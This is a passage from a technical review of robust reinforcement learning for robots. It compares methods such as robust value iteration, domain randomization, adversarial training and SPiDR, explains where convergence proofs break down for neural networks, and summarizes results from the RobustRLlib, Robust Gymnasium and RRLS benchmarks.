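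| Robust value iteration | Shape of the set, distance measure | Search for the worst model in every state | Radius | Best worst-case return | Few states; rectangular set that contains the real dynamics |
| Domain randomization | Parameters to vary | Adjustable simulator | Ranges and distribution | Limit on the gap from the best policy | Exact training; real system among the simulated ones; finite actions or linear dynamics |
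| Force or action adversary | Where the adversary acts | Adversary network | Strength, learning rates, training schedule | Convergence, for randomly replaced actions | Exact best policy in every round |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | Simulators to sample | Network that predicts $\eta$; group of simulators | Two Kullback-Leibler limits, number of samples, penalty weight | Convergence to nearly the worst-case values | Rectangular set; exact expectations |
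| MaxEnt RL | Nothing | None | Entropy coefficient | Lower bound on return over an implied set | Real dynamics in a set whose size emerges only after training |
| SPiDR | Parameters to vary, safety limit | Group of simulators | Ranges, penalty weight | Safety limit holds on the real system | Penalty at least as large as the effect of simulator error |
| Randomized smoothing | Size of observation errors | Noisy copies of each observation | Noise scale | Lower bound on success or return | Unchanged dynamics |
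| Runtime safeguard | Safety limit, disturbance bound | Monitor and backup action | Safety margin | Safety limit always holds | Correct disturbance bound |

The number of settings understates how much tuning a method needs, because the right values can differ from task to task. For their *RobustRLlib* benchmark, Chen and colleagues trained an adversary that applied forces to three simulated walking and hopping robots, and they gave it and the policy equal turns. In a car-racing task, one version of the same method started the adversary only after 300,000 steps, left it inactive half the time, and gave the policy five turns for each of the adversary's. For domain randomization, Chen and colleagues varied every parameter by plus or minus 10 percent on the same three robots and on a robot arm's reaching task.

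### Where the proofs fail for neural networks

Robust value iteration converges because each round shrinks the largest difference, across all states, between any two value estimates. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) identifies this contraction as the main reason researchers can also analyze robust methods that learn from samples.

The basic proof assumes the algorithm stores a separate value for every state. A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for this, so the algorithm estimates values with a formula that has fewer adjustable numbers. After each round, it fits the formula to the new values as closely as possible. This fitting step can increase the largest error.

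Suppose there are two states and every reward is zero, so both states are worth zero. The formula has one adjustable number $w$, and gives the first state the value $w$ and the second the value $2w$. In the data, both states are equally common and equally likely to come next. The uncertainty set, however, lets the adversary choose the next state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a first guess of $w = -1$, one round goes as follows:

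1. The second state has the lower value, −2, so the adversary always chooses it.
2. The new target for both states is $0.9 \times (-2) = -1.8$.
3. The least-squares fit to these targets is $w = -1.08$.

The error has grown by 8 percent, and it grows by the same factor in every later round, so the estimates fall without limit. Without the adversary, the targets would be −1.35 and the fit would be −0.81, so the error would shrink. If each state had its own entry, the robust calculation would also converge to zero.

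Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem when it evaluates a policy from that policy's own data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the Bellman update then shrinks the average squared error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, and that fitting a linear formula never increases this average. This argument fails if worst-case dynamics lead to states that are rare in the data, as they may.

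Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, restore it for linear formulas with an extra condition. For some $\beta$ below 1, every model $P$ in the uncertainty set must satisfy

$$\gamma P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \le \beta\, \hat{P}(s' \mid s, \pi(s))$$

where $\hat{P}$ gives the transition probabilities in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no transition can be more than about 1 percent likelier in the uncertainty set than in the data. In the three-state example, if $p$ can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, no possible data set meets the condition unless $\gamma$ is below two-thirds.

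Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive and show that the calculation can diverge if even one state violates it. Transitions that end the task are exempt, which let them use the method to price financial options. The condition is also unnecessary if the formula computes each value as a weighted average of stored values, because averaging can't increase the largest error.

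Neural networks weaken the proofs further. A computer can find the single best fit for a linear formula exactly, but training a network may stop at a poor fit. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method converges but notes that the proof relies on a convexity condition that neural networks do not meet.

The search for the worst case also becomes approximate. *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a different decision problem. The usual convergence proof applies the same action to two value estimates and shows that the results are closer together. An approximate search might pick very different actions for the two estimates, so the results may not get closer. A learned adversary can likewise pick very different disturbances for the two estimates.

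Kim and Sreenath reduce this problem by having their network predict only the number $\eta$. They prove that an error of $\delta$ in $\eta$ changes the result of one update by at most a constant times $\delta^2$. But sampling introduces another error. In the earlier example, the good outcome had a probability of 0.8, so five samples would miss the bad outcome about a third of the time. The formula would then give about 0.95 instead of the true worst case of 0.70.

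Some papers extend their methods to neural networks by analogy. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* derives a penalty on the weights of a linear value function, then applies a similar penalty to nearly all the parameters of a neural network.

 In this 2025 paper, the linear formula guides the choice of penalty, but the derivation does not cover networks.

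Theory is partly catching up with practice. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) allows value functions of any form, including neural networks, if the problem meets a structural condition. Engineers would still have to show that their problem meets it.

They could also check a network's estimates after training. Suppose that, in every state, the estimate is at most 0.1 higher than the result of one exact robust update for the policy. The estimate can then exceed the policy's true worst-case return by at most $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This check is difficult because it has to cover every state, including those that training never reached.

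### Gains under single disturbances

Without a proof for the trained network, engineers must rely on tests. The broadest comparison so far is *RobustRLlib*, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. Its main part covers 14 robust and 6 standard methods. Some learn online by interacting with a simulator, and others learn offline from a fixed log.

Chen and colleagues trained each method five times, each with a different random seed. They then froze the policies and tested them in 220 altered versions of walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, half for the online methods and half for the offline ones. Each policy ran for 20 episodes per version, and all policies faced the same random conditions. Further tests brought the total to 273 versions.

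The alterations had four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 percent, and the strongest by 40 percent. Scores run from roughly 0 for a very poor policy to 100 for a good reference policy. Robust methods outscored the others by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the strongest, and both groups scored lower at the strongest level than at the mildest.

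Part of this lead comes from the standard algorithms on which the robust methods build. The next table separates the two effects:

| Group of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule or inputs | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, disturbed simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
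| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, learned model of future states | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The last group has the largest lead over the average standard method, but most of that lead disappears when the group is compared with its own base algorithm. An engineer could get much of the benefit by using that base algorithm without the robust additions. However, these figures come from few methods, and two of the offline groups have only one method with a matching base algorithm.

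Training time also complicates the comparison. Two of the online methods, which train against an adversary that falsifies observations, had about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm had 2 million. Chen and colleagues followed the budgets of the original experiments, but the extra training may account for some of the gain. Domain randomization was at a disadvantage because its training ranges were mostly 10 percent, so it had to extrapolate at the three stronger levels.

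The disturbance a method targets did not reliably predict where it would perform best. In tests on a hopping robot, domain randomization was the best online method under changed dynamics, as expected, but also under delays, which its training did not include. A method trained against false observations performed best under both altered observations and altered actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of disturbance.

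### Combined disturbances, safety and camera images

Chen and colleagues then applied several disturbances at once to the strongest online and offline methods. Both fell below half their nominal scores, and the combined disturbances harmed performance more than any single one did.

For the hopping robot, the combination included changes in mass, friction and motor strength, as well as pushes, noisy commands and delays of 8 or 16 milliseconds. The masses stayed between 0.81 and 1.17 times their nominal values, so fairly modest changes caused a large loss. In a second task, in which an arm pushes an object, the masses of the arm's parts varied much more, from 0.03 to 32 times nominal, and few real robots vary that much.

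Changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delays were the second most harmful disturbance for the hopping robot, reducing its score by about two-thirds, because a late correction can make it fall. For the arm, the second most harmful was moving the goal, which reduced its score by about a quarter.

A policy can also achieve a high return while behaving unsafely. In one test, a robot arm had to open a drawer without exceeding a joint-strain budget. The test conditions lay outside the training ranges, and each method had three training runs and 128 episodes per condition. Domain randomization and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes, but domain randomization never stayed within the budget, while SPiDR did in 84 percent of episodes.

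SPiDR trains with a safety limit, but this version of domain randomization did not. The result therefore shows why designers should include the limit, but it does not isolate the value of SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators. The hardware trials described earlier are better evidence for the penalty because both methods had a safety limit.

The same benchmark includes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained it on recordings of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 0.33 under the strongest blur. The size of a change to the image poorly predicted its harm. The blur changed the image by 13 percent, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as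 much and had almost no effect on performance.

Performance in this test measures how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, so a score of 0.95 does not mean the robot inserted the battery 95 percent of the time. The model learned by imitation and used none of the robust methods in the main comparison.

### Two other benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a wider choice of tasks but compares fewer methods. The original collection had more than 60 tasks, and the current documentation lists at least 170. Standard methods lost performance quickly as noise in observations or actions increased, especially when trained without noise. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, also did much worse when gravity and wind varied.

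In two manipulation tasks, Gu and colleagues changed pairs of features together, such as an object's position and color. RSC, which is designed to ignore misleading correlations like these, did better than two other robust methods, so in this case the disturbance a method was designed for did predict which one did best. One safe-learning method did better with noise during training than without it, perhaps because the noise improved exploration.

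In many of these experiments, the disturbances were present during training as well as testing, so the policy could learn to handle them. Gu and colleagues also mostly report ordinary performance, though they mention worst-case return as an alternative measure.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, measure something closer to a worst case. They varied three physical parameters of five simulated robots, tested each policy on a grid of values, and recorded both the lowest and the average score. Each method had ten training runs of 5 million steps. In the table, 0 is the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained on the nominal model, and 1 is the score of M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that chooses the physical parameters:

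| Method | Lowest score on the grid | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Force adversary | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Action adversary | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

Domain randomization had the best average and the second-best worst case. The force adversary improved on TD3 in the worst case but did worse on average. The action adversary did worse than TD3 on both measures. It trained against altered actions, which may have been too different from altered masses and friction.

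The results varied greatly between robots. On a four-legged robot called Ant, domain randomization achieved 6 percent of M2TD3's improvement in the worst case. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, it did at least as well as M2TD3. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is naturally stable, so cautious training adds little. On a humanoid robot, the ten runs varied too much to rank the methods.

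The choice of base algorithm can also reverse a ranking. On Ant, the force adversary had a better worst case than domain randomization when both used TD3. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), the force adversary used an older base algorithm, and domain randomization did better on Ant.

### When a simple method is enough

Domain randomization has the strongest record on real hardware. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes robots that pushed objects without further training after moving from simulation, and a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom that turned objects using camera images. Another system gradually widened its training ranges and learned to handle a physical Rubik's Cube. Domain randomization also combines easily with whichever standard algorithm works best for the task.

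Training with disturbances can also help agents handle kinds of disturbance that the training left out. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies such training to software agents that use digital tools. The training altered the agents' observations, actions and rewards but did not include tool failures. It still closed 27 percent of the performance gap that tool failures caused.

Wider randomization ranges do not always make a policy more robust. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three standard algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, either without randomization or with one of four sets of ranges. They then tested the policies on robots whose masses differed from nominal by 15 to 30 percent, along with other changes.

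Training ranges that covered the test conditions did not consistently do better than narrower ones. In an object-spinning task, a range of 15 percent worked well even though it covered none of the test conditions. Very wide ranges make the task harder to learn and leave less training for each kind of robot. Hamed and colleagues tested only the best training run of each method, so an engineer who trains once may get a worse policy.

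An accurate simulator therefore remains important. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* cites a four-legged robot for which randomization was not enough until engineers improved the model of its motors. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first measuring the important dynamics, then randomizing what remains uncertain, and finally testing the policy on both the nominal model and settings left out of training.

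A simple method is a reasonable choice if failures are recoverable, the simulator includes the main physical effects, and engineers can test the policy under realistic conditions. Even randomization may be unnecessary if a well-tuned standard policy meets the requirement in those tests, as MaxEnt RL with a large entropy coefficient sometimes did in the experiments with changed masses. Comparing a standard method with a robust one is fair only if engineers tune both with equal care.

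### When the worst case needs a formal method

Average performance is a poor criterion if a rare environment can cause serious harm. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that this criterion can be unacceptable when safety or regulation requires good performance in environments that count little toward the average, and when engineers cannot test those environments adequately.

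The Ant results support this argument, since domain randomization raised the average score but barely improved the lowest. They are evidence for optimizing the worst case, but not for having a proof. M2TD3 uses neural networks and alternating updates, and its training is not guaranteed to find the best policy for a worst case over linked physical parameters.

The evidence for provable guarantees comes from smaller problems. Petrik and Russell's lower bounds held in every repetition of their RiverSwim test. Wendl and colleagues' reachability analysis showed that training against simulated attacks did not improve the provable return, which tests would have missed.

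Formal methods also let engineers limit the proof to the parts of a system where it is practical. They can prove safety through a runtime safeguard, train the main network with domain randomization, and test its ordinary performance.

### Worst cases that a benchmark can miss

A grid contains only some of the environments in an uncertainty set, so the lowest score on it may be higher than the true minimum. Suppose a controller fails only when a pole's length lies in a band covering 1 percent of the allowed range. If the band is equally likely to be anywhere, ten evenly spaced test values will miss it more than nine times out of ten. A finer grid soon becomes impractical, because even ten values per parameter make 1,000 environments with three parameters and 10 billion with ten.

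The main comparison in *RobustRLlib* mostly changes one factor at a time, so it leaves out combinations that could be much worse. It also reports averages, which can hide a very low score in one environment.

Rare failures within one environment are also easy to miss. With five training runs and 20 episodes each, a method has 100 episodes per condition. If its policies fall once in 200 episodes on average, there is a 61 percent chance of seeing no falls.

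An adversary can find harmful disturbances that random tests miss. Gu and colleagues used a large language model to choose false observations for a four-legged robot, and the robot's performance fell further than under random noise from the same range. A stronger adversary might have found even more harmful disturbances. All these tests run in simulators, so they miss any real effect that the simulator leaves out.

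A benchmark can disprove a guarantee. Suppose a method guarantees an expected return of at least 50 for every mass within 20 percent of nominal. If the policy averages 30 over many runs with the mass 15 percent above nominal and everything else unchanged, the guarantee is false, and engineers have to look for an error in the proof, its assumptions or the code.
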